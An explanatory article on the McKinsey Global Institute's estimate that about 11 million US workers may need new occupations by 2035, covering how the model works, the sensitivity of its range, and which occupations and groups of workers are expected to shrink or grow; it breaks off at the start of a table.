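# McKinsey's estimate that 11 million US workers may need new occupations by 2035

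## What the estimate says

On September 29, 2026, the McKinsey Global Institute published *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that about 11 million US workers, or about 7 percent of current employees, may need to change occupation by 2035. The institute gives artificial intelligence as one cause, alongside other kinds of automation and broader structural trends in the economy. Under other assumptions, the report estimates that the number could be as low as 6 million or as high as 16 million.

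### The institute and its parent firm

Senior partners of McKinsey & Company lead the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's business and economics research arm, according to the Hinrich Foundation's profile, *McKinsey Global Institute*. The partners also pay for it. No business, government or other institution commissions the research, according to Altiorem's profile of the same name.

The World Economic Forum's *McKinsey Global Institute* describes McKinsey as a management consulting firm that advises clients in the private, public and social sectors on strategy, technology and building workforces. Some of the institute's directors also do this client work. McKinsey's *Our People* lists one who advises healthcare institutions and governments and another who helps financial companies with strategy and risk. Catlin, one of the five authors, is both a director of the institute and a senior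 partner of the firm.

No client paid for this result, but McKinsey has a commercial stake in the subject. Its possible customers include companies that expect to retrain thousands of people and companies that want to automate. McKinsey could benefit both from a large number of occupation changes, which strengthens the case for workforce advice, and from a forecast of more jobs overall, which reassures executives who are buying automation. This stake is a good reason to examine the assumptions closely, but it isn't evidence that the number is wrong.

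### Occupations, groups and the range

An occupation here means a kind of work, such as cashier, dishwasher or project manager, regardless of employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs, sorts occupations into 23 broad occupational groups, such as office and administrative support or healthcare support. The institute uses 22 of them, leaving out the military. A payroll clerk who becomes a billing clerk has changed occupation but stayed in the same group.

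That distinction also explains a second figure often quoted with the first. In *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, a commentary written with Eric Kutcher, the firm's chair for North America, Catlin (2026) says an average of 770,000 workers a year will need to "cross occupational lines." That is 7.7 million people over ten years, well short of 11 million. The two figures are consistent if the 770,000 are people who leave their whole occupational group, for example by moving from retail to healthcare, as Gioino (2026) explains in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*. On that reading, about seven in ten of the 11 million would have to leave their group, and the remaining 3.3 million or so would change occupations within it. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, a newsletter for finance executives, instead gives 770,000 as the yearly number who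 may need to change occupations at all, which leaves more than 3 million of the 11 million unaccounted for.

The 11 million figure is the base case, the result under the institute's central assumptions. The estimate varies with automation adoption, which is how much employers actually use AI and other automation rather than what the technology could do. It also varies with how far that use reduces labor demand, the number of workers employers need. The institute counts labor demand in full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs count as one. If 11 million is 7 percent of employees, the low end of the range is a little under 4 percent and the high end is about 10 percent.

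The institute's range of 6 to 16 million shows how the model's result changes under different assumptions about adoption and demand. Unlike a poll's margin of error, which is based on sample size, the range has no stated probability of containing the true number. If the true pace of adoption lies outside the paces the institute tried, the true number can lie outside the range too.

### Four events in one working life

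Much of the confusion about the estimate comes from conflating events that feel similar to the person experiencing them. Suppose a woman named Ruth has worked for ten years as an administrative assistant at an insurance company.

First, the insurer installs software that books meetings, drafts letters and writes up minutes. Ruth keeps her job but now spends her mornings checking the drafts and sorting out the cases the software gets wrong. Ramírez and colleagues expect this kind of change to be typical in the coming decade. They estimate that more than 70 percent of workers could face some reinvention of their work, meaning that new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time.

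Then a hospital offers Ruth a better-paid job, and she takes it. She has a new employer in a new industry, but she is still an administrative assistant.

Two years later the hospital closes her department and lays her off. Ruth is now what labor statisticians call a displaced worker, a person who lost a job through a closure or layoff. After three bad months, a law firm hires her, again as an administrative assistant.

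Finally, the law firm stops replacing assistants who leave, other firms do the same, and openings become scarce. Ruth retrains and becomes a project manager. This is an occupational transition, and it is the only event in Ruth's story that counts toward the 11 million. A transition doesn't require losing a job, since the law firm could have moved her into the new post itself.

The institute defines a transitioning worker as one who moves into a different occupation after demand for labor in their current one declines. An assistant who switched to project management out of boredom, while demand for assistants was growing, would not count. The 11 million figure covers only workers whom falling demand may push into a different occupation by 2035, and excludes people who change occupations for other reasons, such as pay, health or a move across the country.

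The number of moves that count as a change of occupation also depends on how finely the analyst divides occupations. EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* reports that a related McKinsey study of November 2026 mapped work activities across about 900 occupations. In a list that long, some occupations will be so similar that a worker can move between them with a few weeks of practice, while other moves mean starting again. The 11 million figure counts both kinds of move equally, so their difficulty has to be estimated separately.

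### What "may need to" means

The phrase contains two separate conditions, and most retellings lose at least one of them.

The 11 million figure comes from a model. Ramírez and colleagues state in a footnote that their figures are "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change." The estimate means that if employers adopt automation at about the assumed pace, and adoption cuts labor demand by about the assumed amount, then about 11 million people will be in occupations that no longer have enough jobs for them. Nobody could have counted these workers in 2026, because the declines in demand that would displace them lie mostly in the future.

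"Need to" describes a worker's position and leaves open what the worker then does. A person whose occupation is shrinking can retire early, wait out a long spell of unemployment or give up looking for work. Ramírez and colleagues allow for this when they write that workers "move—or fail to move," but their glossary defines a transitioning worker as somebody who does move. The difference will matter when somebody checks the estimate in 2035. Suppose the records then show that only 5 million workers changed occupations. Automation could have spread slowly, so that the need never fully arose. It could also be that all 11 million needed new occupations and 6 million never found one, which would be a much worse outcome than the estimate describes.

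Coverage began to word the estimate more strongly on the day it was published. The headline of Broderick (2026), *AI could force 11 million Americans into new careers by 2035*, uses "could force" and names AI alone as the cause, though the story's summary keeps "may need to." Four days later, Gioino wrote that AI and automation "will cut" demand for about 36 million jobs. McKinsey partners Kutcher and Catlin also shift from "may" to "will," writing that 11 million Americans "may need to" leave a shrinking occupation and, in the next sentence, that 770,000 a year "will need to" cross into another field.

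*Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (Gioino, 2026) repeats the 11 million figure in its coverage of a November study on how the effects differ by race and region. That study, by a sister body called the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, builds on the September report, so the repeated figure does not independently support the estimate.

### Two misreadings

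McKinsey's figure of 11 million refers to workers who may need new occupations, but it is often mistaken for a forecast of layoffs. Press accounts add to the confusion by using the word "displaced". In October, for example, Gioino wrote of "displaced workers" where the institute refers to transitioning workers. As the case of Ruth shows, a layoff or a change of occupation can happen without the other. Employers can shrink an occupation for years without layoffs if they don't replace people who quit or retire. Job seekers are then affected most, because they find fewer openings of the kind they are used to.

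In the institute's base case, automation removes demand equal to about 36 million jobs while growth creates about 41 million, so the institute does not predict a shortage of jobs. It describes the coming problem as "mobility, not scarcity." It worries that the new jobs will be hard to reach, and finds that only about one worker in seven has a direct route into one.

This correction is only partly reassuring, because some of the 11 million would still be laid off as demand for their work fell. The estimate combines them with people who would change occupations before losing their jobs, and the two groups could fare very differently.

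The other mistake concerns hours. Estrada reports McKinsey's finding that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, and adds at once that half the workforce will not disappear as a result. Why not? Because an hour that a machine takes over is not always an hour that the employer stops paying for. McKinsey distinguishes two outcomes, which EconoTimes sets out. In displacement, automation reduces the employer's need for labor. In augmentation, the worker stays and fills the freed time with more output or with new activities. (Displacement in this sense happens to hours. A displaced worker, in the statisticians' sense, is a person without a job.)

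In the November study, McKinsey expects the share of automated hours that are displaced to be 36 percent for Asian workers, 37 percent for White workers, 40 percent for Black workers and 41 percent for Latino workers. If automation takes over a little more than half of current work hours and about two-fifths of those are displaced, the loss is a little more than a fifth of all hours. This agrees with McKinsey's estimate that automation could reduce current work hours by about 21 percent. The share of employees who may need new occupations is lower, at 7 percent, because new demand makes up for part of the lost hours and Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the shift to take place within occupations, so that most of the people affected would not have to leave theirs.

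The same reasoning applies to office and administrative support, where McKinsey thinks automation could take over roughly 80 percent of current hours. In an office of five assistants who each work 40 hours a week, software would take over 160 of the 200 total hours. If the employer has no further use for two-fifths of the freed time, it would cut 64 hours, or about one and a half full-time posts, and move the other 96 hours to different work. If it has no use for any of the freed time, it would cut four of the five posts.

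The two-fifths is an average over the whole economy, and there is reason to think office work is above it. McKinsey expects displacement mostly where tasks are standardized, easy to check and of little consequence if done wrong. Gioino cites the firm's example of answering a routine billing question, as opposed to adjusting a patient's dose of medication. Much office support work looks more like the billing question. Ruth's old colleagues may therefore lose more than one and a half posts in five, though they would lose four in five only if their employer found nothing else for them to do.

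Ramírez and colleagues cite the spreadsheet as a precedent. Electronic spreadsheets, which came on the market in the late 1970s, did in seconds what took an accounting clerk a day. The accounting profession survived, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to grow faster than average over the next decade. This example is a fair argument against equating automated hours with lost jobs. But the clerical jobs that consisted of manual calculation disappeared, and the people who held them are the closer parallel to the workers in this estimate.

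### What the evidence has to answer

The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast employers will adopt automation and how much labor they will then do without. Other forecasters have made different assumptions. Compared with the long record of how often Americans change occupations, 11 million can look large or fairly ordinary.

The institute's finding that so few workers have a direct way into a growing job depends on the rules its researchers use to grade a move. Real workers may manage moves graded as hard, or fail at ones graded as easy.

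Kutcher and Catlin think the barriers can be lowered, because many of the degrees and certificates that employers ask for are required only by habit and not by law. There are now records and trials that help show whether workers like Ruth would get the better job if the requirement were dropped, and whether retraining would help those who lack the skills as well as the certificate.

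## How the model arrives at 11 million

McKinsey's researchers start from hours of work and end with a number of workers. For each occupation they estimate how much labor demand automation will remove by 2035 and how much demand other changes in the economy will add. Where the additions are larger, the occupation grows and none of its workers count toward the 11 million. Where the removals are larger, the occupation shrinks, and the gap is its contribution to the total. In one line:

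jobs in 2035 = jobs today − jobs' worth of work that automation removes + jobs' worth of work that new demand adds

### Which hours a machine could work

To estimate what automation removes, the researchers first assess what machines can do. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute judges this. Two of its seven authors also wrote the September 2026 report.

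McKinsey breaks about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and from O*NET, a federal database of what each occupation involves. For each activity, it identifies the capabilities required, such as natural language, logical reasoning, fine motor control or sensing another person's mood, and how proficient a person has to be in each. It then compares that level with what existing technology can do, including technology that has worked only in a laboratory. Hours spent on activities that the technology can do at the required level count as automatable.

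In November 2025, the institute estimated that machines could in theory cover 57 percent of US work hours. Software, which the institute calls "agents" whether or not it uses AI, could cover 44 percent, and robots the other 13. Nonphysical work takes up 65 percent of all hours and physical work 35 percent, so machines could in theory do about two-thirds of the nonphysical work and a little over a third of the physical. The 57 percent is the more cautious estimate, based on what the institute calls the late scenario of expert estimates. The early scenario gives 65 percent.

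The method probably overstates what can be automated in some cases, because a robot that folds towels in a laboratory is a long way from one that a hotel would buy. It probably understates it in others, because the researchers define the capabilities an activity needs by how people do it now, and software often gets the same result in a different way. Ruth, the administrative assistant, might phone four people to find a time for a meeting, which takes language and some tact. A shared calendar makes the calls unnecessary without needing either skill. Yee and colleagues write that companies gain most from redesigning whole workflows, and an inventory of activities is poorly suited to measuring work that a redesign eliminates.

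An occupation with high technical potential for automation won't necessarily shrink. Agents could do most of the work in jobs that make up about 30 percent of the workforce, including those of accountants, lawyers and software developers, yet official forecasters expect accounting to grow faster than average. In the best-known case, radiology, Yee and colleagues report that employment grew by about 3 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, while AI was getting better at reading scans. The Mayo Clinic has enlarged its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models for image analysis.

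### How much of it employers will use

Automation adoption depends on wages, the cost of installing and running the technology, the time needed to develop a working product, and public policy. Estrada reports that McKinsey assumes automation could take over more than half of US work hours within a decade.

McKinsey's other figures, a 21 percent cut in hours with roughly 38 percent of automated hours displaced, imply that about 55 percent of hours would be automated (21 divided by 0.38). That is nearly all of the 57 percent that machines could do in 2025. Employers would have to use almost all the automation technology that existed in 2025 or, more plausibly, a smaller share of the much larger amount that will exist by 2035.

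Either way, this schedule is fast by McKinsey's past standards. In November 2025, Yee and colleagues warned that adoption "may take decades." In a 2017 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, McKinsey's researchers estimated that half of work activities would be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. The earliest date they thought plausible was 2035, which is now the base case.

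Adoption is unlikely to be equally fast everywhere. An employer can add software to an office in weeks, while robots need capital and floor space. Yee and colleagues put the price of an advanced humanoid robot at $150,000 to $500,000 and estimate it would have to fall to $20,000 to $50,000 for large-scale use. Most such robots also run for only two to four hours on a charge. The law is a limited obstacle, since only about 10 percent of occupations require a legally mandated skill.

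### From hours to jobs

The US economy has roughly 170 million jobs, and 21 percent of that is about 36 million. So the 21 percent of hours in the press accounts and the 36 million jobs in the September report are the same quantity in different units. Many of the lost hours are small parts of the workweeks of people who keep their jobs.

McKinsey reduces 55 percent of hours to 21 percent by assuming that employers will do without the labor in only about two-fifths of the hours they automate. This may be the hardest number in the model to observe in advance, because it is a forecast of managers' decisions, which the technology doesn't determine.

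Yee and colleagues describe a regional lender that used AI agents to modernize its banking application for small businesses, with each developer working alongside 15 to 20 agents. The code was up to 70 percent accurate in early results, and the bank estimates that agents could cut the human hours needed for the whole project by up to half. Whether the bank then needs half as many developers depends on how many other old applications it wants to modernize and whether cheaper software leads it to order more. Yee and colleagues expect most companies to put part of the freed capacity into more valuable work and take the rest as savings.

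The result is sensitive to small changes in this assumption. With 55 percent of hours automated, each additional percentage point of displacement removes demand for about 0.9 million jobs. If employers displaced half of the automated hours instead of 38 percent, automation would remove demand for about 47 million jobs rather than 36 million.

### What new demand adds

McKinsey weighs the 36 million against new demand equivalent to about 41 million jobs. Ramírez and colleagues attribute this demand to three sources. An aging population and rising living standards increase demand for care and other services that are hard to automate. The AI boom and the modernization of infrastructure require builders and technical staff. AI will also create jobs that nobody can yet describe.

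Press coverage of the report attributes about 18 million jobs to rising living standards, 8 million to aging, and between 0.5 million and 2 million to new occupations. That would leave roughly 13 million to 14.5 million for the building boom, the technology sector and everything else.

If these figures are right, the forecast hardly depends on jobs that don't exist yet, which sceptics of optimistic forecasts often attack, because they make up at most 5 percent of the total. The 8 million from aging is fairly safe, since the people who will be 80 in 2035 are already 70. The 18 million is larger and more doubtful, because it requires incomes to rise and the people who receive the extra income to spend it on things that other people make or do. If most of the gains from automation went to a small number of shareholders who saved them, much of that demand might not appear.

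### Two invented occupations

The number of people who need to change occupations depends on where the new demand falls. Suppose an economy has only two occupations, caregivers and clerks, with one million full-time jobs in each. Employers automate half the hours in both and no longer need workers for two-fifths of those hours, so demand falls by 200,000 jobs in each occupation. As the population ages and people get richer, demand rises by 370,000 jobs for caregivers but only 80,000 for clerks.

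| | Caregivers (invented) | Clerks (invented) | Both together | McKinsey's base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand that automation removes | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 36 million |
| Demand that growth adds | 370,000 | 80,000 | 450,000 | 41 million |
| Removed demand offset in the same occupation | 200,000 | 80,000 | 280,000 | 25 million |
| Workers left over | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 11 million |
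| Net change in jobs | +170,000 | −120,000 | +50,000 | +5 million |

Automation affects the two occupations equally. Caregivers still have enough work because growth adds more caregiving jobs than automation removes, but 120,000 clerks can no longer work as clerks. The economy as a whole has 50,000 more jobs than before.

The invented numbers are roughly proportional to McKinsey's. In McKinsey's estimate, automation removes 36 million jobs' worth of demand, of which about 25 million comes back in the same occupations and 11 million does not. Subtracting that 25 million from the 41 million jobs' worth of new demand leaves 16 million additional jobs in growing occupations, 5 million more than the 11 million workers from shrinking occupations would need. This arithmetic is the basis for the institute's claim that the coming problem is mobility.

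The subtraction relies on a definition from an earlier version of the model. McKinsey's *生成式AI和美国工作的未来* (2023), a Chinese website's copy of the firm's English-language report on generative AI and American work, defines transitions as "jobs in net declining occupations" compared with a 2030 baseline. The base-case totals are consistent with this definition.

Because the model counts net changes in employment, it misses some movement between jobs. According to a footnote in the 2023 report, employment may fall in specific occupations even when the broader category is growing. Gains can also offset losses within a single occupation. If hospitals in Houston hire 10,000 more billing clerks and insurers in Hartford need 10,000 fewer, the net change is zero and the model counts nobody, although a clerk in Hartford may well have to find other work.

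### Where the extra 5 million jobs come from

McKinsey reportedly ties total employment in its model to Bureau of Labor Statistics projections. In August 2025 the Bureau projected that the economy would add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034, close to the 5 million difference between McKinsey's 41 million and 36 million.

When a modeler anchors total employment above today's level, more automation produces more movement between occupations but can never produce a net loss of jobs. In the example of the caregivers and clerks, if automation went much further than expected and took over 70 percent of hours, with employers displacing half of those hours, each occupation would lose 350,000 jobs' worth of demand. With the same new demand as before, total employment would fall by 250,000. But if the modeler has fixed the total in advance at 50,000 more jobs than today, new demand has to rise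 from 450,000 to 750,000.

The Bureau's projections also assume full employment in the target year, because they are meant to describe long-run trends, not recessions. That assumption is sensible for a student choosing a course of study, but it makes the projections a poor test of whether AI will cause mass unemployment, since it excludes that outcome from the start.

The claim that the country will have more jobs in 2035 than in 2026 is largely an input to the model, though headlines treated it as the report's good news. It may well be true. Yee and colleagues note that US demand for labor has stayed strong through several earlier waves of automation, but add that AI may not follow the pattern. In November 2025 they treated the question of whether enough new jobs would appear as beyond the scope of their research. Ten months later the institute published a number for it. To the extent that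 the number comes from the Bureau, it is not new evidence about AI.

This problem affects the 11 million less than the 5 million, because the 11 million depends on how demand is distributed among occupations as well as on the total. But a lower total would still increase it. If the 41 million turned out to be 31 million, with the shortfall spread evenly, growth would offset less of what automation removes, so more workers would need new occupations, and fewer growing occupations would be available to them.

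### Retirements and quits

Employers can shrink an occupation by not replacing people who leave, so the number of jobs that disappear can exceed the number of workers who have to change occupations.

Suppose that 18 percent of the million clerks in the example, or 180,000 people, retire over the ten years. Employers need 120,000 fewer clerks, so they leave 120,000 of the posts empty and hire 60,000 new clerks to fill the rest. None of the original clerks has had to change occupation, but the model would still record 120,000 transitions because the 2023 definition counts jobs.

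Ordinary quits have the same effect. A clerk who leaves to become a real estate agent, for reasons unrelated to automation, vacates a job that the employer no longer wants to fill.

The September report's definition of a transitioning worker excludes retirees, since they don't move into a different occupation. But the published totals fit the 2023 rule, which counts jobs without subtracting workers who leave. If the institute calculated the 11 million that way, the figure is better read as the number of jobs that shrinking occupations will lose than as the number of people who will be forced out of them. The difference could be large, because ten years is about a quarter of a working life and many workers could retire in that time.

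This is only partly reassuring. Retirements happen steadily across every workplace, while closures and reorganizations happen all at once. If a call center shuts in 2029, its 30-year-olds lose their jobs along with its 64-year-olds. Young people who would have entered a shrinking occupation also lose out, but they don't count as transitioning workers because they were never in it.

Aging also complicates the projected job gains. Labor demand measures how many workers employers need, whether or not they can find them. Ramírez and colleagues expect more jobs in 2035 "but with fewer workers," so some of the 16 million additional jobs in growing occupations might stay vacant.

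### What moves the result from 6 to 16 million

The range depends on two assumptions, the pace of adoption and its effect on labor demand. In the invented economy, these correspond to the share of hours that automation takes over and the share of those hours that employers displace. The table below varies both shares and holds new demand constant. Its last column scales the results so that the base case equals 11 million. The table illustrates how such a model behaves and does not reproduce McKinsey's scenarios.

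| Hours automated | Share of them displaced | Jobs' worth of demand removed per occupation | Clerks left over | Scaled to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 43% | 34% | 146,000 | 66,000 | 6 million |
| 50% | 40% | 200,000 | 120,000 | 11 million |
| 57% | 45% | 257,000 | 177,000 | 16 million |
| 70% | 50% | 350,000 | 270,000 | 25 million |

The estimate rises from 6 million to 16 million if the automated share increases from 43 to 57 percent and the displaced share from 34 to 45 percent. Reasonable people could disagree by more than that about either share.

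The result is so sensitive because it is the difference between two large numbers. New demand offsets the first 80,000 clerks' jobs lost, so every job lost beyond that adds one clerk to the number left over. When automation removes 28 percent more demand than in the base case, the number of clerks left over rises by nearly half. Across the whole economy, slightly more automation would also tip occupations that are expected to grow only a little into decline, adding their workers to the count.

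The first and last rows lie outside McKinsey's range, though neither is absurd. If automation reached only 20 percent of work hours by 2035, ordinary growth would offset the job losses and no clerk would have to change occupations. If it reached 70 percent and employers kept only half of the freed labor, the number of workers needing new occupations would be more than double the base case.

### The pace of AI and the pace of firms

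Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the estimate's starting figures for what the technology can do were too low. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. An assessment of machine capabilities from November 2025 is therefore several doublings old, at least for software work.

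The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that AI experts had underestimated AI, and that professional forecasters and the public had underestimated it by more. Customers are evidently also buying AI faster than forecasters expected. In one of Todd's examples, forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

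But buying a tool doesn't by itself reduce the number of people a firm needs, and firms have been slow to absorb new technology. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread and that industrial robots followed a similar path. Cloud computing is a better comparison because it is software and needs no new factory. It was widely available by the mid-2000s, but in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications on it.

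AI has an advantage over these precedents because workers can start using it without waiting for their employer. Yee and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft survey in which about 75 percent of knowledge workers already used AI tools in some form, even where their companies had not formally deployed any. But if an assistant drafts letters with a chatbot and finishes early, the insurer still needs as many assistants until a manager notices, reorganizes the department and decides not to fill the next vacancy. Workers are adopting AI faster than most forecasts predicted, but much less is known about how quickly employers will reorganize in response.

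If the second stage speeds up, automation could eliminate jobs years early, but job growth would not speed up to match, because the population would age on schedule and hospitals and housing would take as long to build as before. If the 11 million transitions came in six years instead of ten, the yearly number would rise from 1.1 million to about 1.8 million. Retirements would have less time to absorb the losses, and some of the growing jobs that the model pairs with those workers would not exist yet.

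## Which occupations are expected to shrink and grow

Ramírez and colleagues expect office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics to lose the most jobs by 2035. They expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management. Most of the shrinking occupations pay poorly, while most of the growing ones pay well.

### Why demand falls

Office and administrative support faces the largest losses, according to Catlin and Kutcher, whose main example is Ruth, an administrative assistant. Her work is largely scheduling, drafting and record-keeping, which software can do and a colleague can check quickly. Postal mail sorters, whom the federal classification also counts as office staff, face a much steeper fall than most. EconoTimes reports that McKinsey expects demand for them to drop by more than half between 2025 and 2035. AI is only part of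 the cause, since people send fewer letters now and machines have sorted mail for decades.

Retail loses work for cashiers and salespeople to online shopping as well as to machines. In *Employment Projections* (2026), released on August 27, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects e-commerce to keep limiting employment in stores and AI tools in the sales process to eliminate jobs.

Online shopping adds work in transportation and logistics because someone still has to pack and deliver the goods. McKinsey nevertheless expects this work to shrink, and it regards physical tasks as increasingly exposed to robotics. Hand packers are among the occupations it expects to decline. A packing station suits a robot better than most workplaces do because the floor is flat, the objects are familiar and dropping a box does little harm. McKinsey also expects dishwashers to decline, although they belong to none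 of the three groups.

### Why demand rises

Demand for healthcare grows as the population ages and more people live with heart disease, cancer and diabetes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects private healthcare and social assistance to add more than 2.2 million jobs by 2035, about 37 percent of all new jobs. The gains include 847,300 home health and personal care aides, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Nurse practitioners are the fastest-growing occupation, at 41 percent.

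Machines cannot yet do most of the work in caregiving, construction or maintenance. McKinsey estimated in November 2025 that around 70 percent of caregiving tasks need hands-on abilities that AI agents and robots lack, according to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. In construction, maintenance and other jobs with unpredictable surroundings, the firm found that more than 80 percent of hours go to physical tasks that robots could not yet do.

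Construction also benefits directly from AI, because data centers need buildings, wiring and power. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* tracked five industries involved in the build-out, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing. Since 2023 they have added roughly 320,000 more jobs than broader trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. In the year to June 2026, hourly earnings at electrical contractors rose by nearly 8 percent. This is the most visible part of McKinsey's growth forecast so far, but it may not last until 2035. Data centers need many electricians during construction but few once they are running, so these jobs depend on companies continuing to build at the present rate.

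Some fast-growing occupations are also expected to add very few jobs. The Bureau expects employment to rise by 36.5 percent for solar panel installers and 29.5 percent for wind turbine technicians, which would add fewer than 15,000 jobs in total.

Management relies on judgment, coordination and accountability, and Estrada reports from McKinsey's findings that AI is more likely to help people than replace them in this kind of work. It also creates new duties, such as checking AI-generated work and redesigning workflows. But demand for managers also depends on demand for the work they oversee. The Bureau expects health services managers to be among the occupations that add the most jobs, while it expects supervisors of retail sales workers to lose 52,500.

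The urbanist Richard Florida told Gioino that many service workers would instead move into "wellness" work, such as fitness and dermatology, and that some old service jobs would turn into much better-paid ones. The Bureau's projections for 2024 to 2034 offer only mild support, with personal care and service occupations expected to grow somewhat faster than average.

McKinsey found that about 76 percent of the growing jobs cannot be done remotely. An office worker who wants one will usually need to live within commuting distance of a hospital, building site or data center.

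### What 80 percent of office hours means

Describing McKinsey's figure for office and administrative support, Catlin and Kutcher write that automation "could take on 80 percent of the hours," while Estrada describes the hours as "potentially automated." Either phrase could mean that software replaces the worker for those hours or only helps.

Ramírez and colleagues define automation as using technology for activities "that would otherwise require human effort." An hour therefore counts as automated when technology does the work, whatever happens to the worker, so the 80 percent seems to include augmented hours as well as displaced ones. If software drafts Ruth's letters while she spends the morning on difficult cases, the drafting hours count toward the 80 percent even though she keeps her job. Hours she spends typing the letters herself don't count, even if she has a better keyboard.

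The totals support this reading. The Bureau projects a loss of 752,100 office support jobs, or 4 percent of the group, which implies that the group has about 18.8 million jobs. If automating 80 percent of the hours removed 80 percent of the jobs, demand for office support would fall by the equivalent of about 15 million jobs. That would be over 40 percent of the 36 million that McKinsey expects automation to remove from the whole economy, though the group has only 11 percent of the jobs. If employers displaced the same 38 percent of automated hours in offices as elsewhere, the loss would be equivalent to about 5.7 million jobs, before any new demand made up for it. The true share for offices is probably higher than 38 percent, for the reasons given earlier, but far below 100 percent.

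A smaller doubt is whether Estrada's "potentially" refers to what technology will be able to do by 2035 or to what employers will have adopted by then. The 80 percent figure for one group most likely measures adoption, because the matching figure for the whole economy, just over half of hours, does.

### The pay pattern

McKinsey ranks jobs by pay and divides them into five groups of equal size. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70 percent of declining employment is in the two lowest-paid groups, while roughly 60 percent of growing employment is in the two highest-paid. Gioino reports that workers on lower wages are 7.6 times as likely to have to change occupation as those on higher wages.

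A ratio alone doesn't show how large the risks are, but they can be roughly estimated. If "declining employment" refers to the 11 million, about 7.7 million of those workers are in the bottom two wage quintiles, which contain some 63 million employees, so their risk is about one in eight. If "higher-wage" refers to the top two quintiles, the risk for those workers is about one in sixty.

McKinsey's ratio depends on how employers respond to AI as well as on which work AI can affect, so an occupation with high exposure to AI won't necessarily shrink. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, found greater exposure among better-paid workers, depending on how they use AI. But if software took over half the hours of both a lawyer and a billing clerk, McKinsey would expect the law firm to find other work for the lawyer and the billing office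 to hire fewer clerks.

Growing jobs tend to pay well, but healthcare support is a large exception. About 92 percent of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two pay quintiles, according to Catlin and Kutcher, and the Bureau expects this occupational group to grow faster than any other, by 13.3 percent. Home health and personal care aides alone account for about one in seven of the net new jobs in its projections. A cashier who became an aide would move from a shrinking occupation to a growing one but might earn little more.

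There are also too few growing jobs at the lower end of the wage scale. If growing employment means the 16 million additional jobs in growing occupations, only about 6.4 million of them are outside the top two wage quintiles, while the bottom two quintiles would lose 7.7 million jobs. Even if displaced low-wage workers took all 6.4 million, more than a million of them would still need a job in the top two quintiles or a vacancy left by another worker.

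### Who holds the shrinking jobs

Women hold most office support jobs. Quartz reported that in McKinsey's 2023 forecast, women were 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation because so many of them work in offices and customer service. The gap may be narrower in the new estimate, because in 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute still placed transportation, where most workers are men, among the growing fields.

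McKinsey's 2021 forecast found that Americans without a college degree were 1.3 times as likely to need a new occupation as those with one, according to *The trends accelerated by COVID-19*. It also projected more changes of occupation for younger Europeans than for older ones. The pandemic shaped that forecast, so both results are only a rough guide to the effects of AI. But McKinsey's 2026 work also suggests a burden on the young, since EconoTimes reports that much of the labor that automation could remove is routine work in entry-level jobs.

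In the November 2026 study, Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations with the steepest declines. They hold 37 percent of mail sorting jobs, about three times their share of the workforce. Gioino reports that Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packing jobs, 2.3 times their share. Physical work takes up 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 39 percent of Latino workers' hours, compared with 26 percent for White workers. Rural workers do more physical work than urban workers and hold 28 percent of mail carrier and dishwasher jobs.

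McKinsey also projected how total hours of work would change by 2035 for each racial and ethnic group, based on the jobs its members hold today. Hours would grow for every group, but less for Latino workers (1.4 percent) and Black workers (2.1 percent) than for White workers (3.4 percent) and Asian workers (5.8 percent).

### The official projections

For most occupational groups, the Bureau of Labor Statistics agrees with McKinsey on whether employment will grow or shrink. It now expects the economy to add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, up from 5.2 million in its previous projection.

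| Kind of work | McKinsey, to 2035 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | Shrinks, with the largest losses | −4.0%, or −752,100 jobs |
| Retail and sales | Shrinks | −1.4% in sales occupations |
| Transportation and logistics | Shrinks | +3.1%, or +207,300 jobs, in the transportation and warehousing industry |
| Healthcare | Grows | +13.3% in support, +8.0% among practitioners and technical staff |
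| Construction | Grows | Faster than average in the 2024–34 edition |
| Management | Grows | Faster than average in the 2024–34 edition |

McKinsey and the Bureau of Labor Statistics disagree most about transportation. The Bureau expects growing online orders to support employment in transportation and warehousing, and its 2024–34 edition projected that transportation and material moving occupations would grow faster than average (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). McKinsey held a similar view three years ago. Its current forecast of a decline in transportation depends more on robots being deployed on schedule than its forecasts for the other two shrinking fields do.

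A smaller disagreement is about factory jobs. Catlin and Kutcher say production fabrication jobs are likely to grow, while the Bureau expects production occupations as a whole to shrink by 0.4 percent.

On size, the two forecasts are far apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists thirty occupations, including these:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Change by 2035 | Percent | Median pay, 2025 |
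|---|---|---|---|---|
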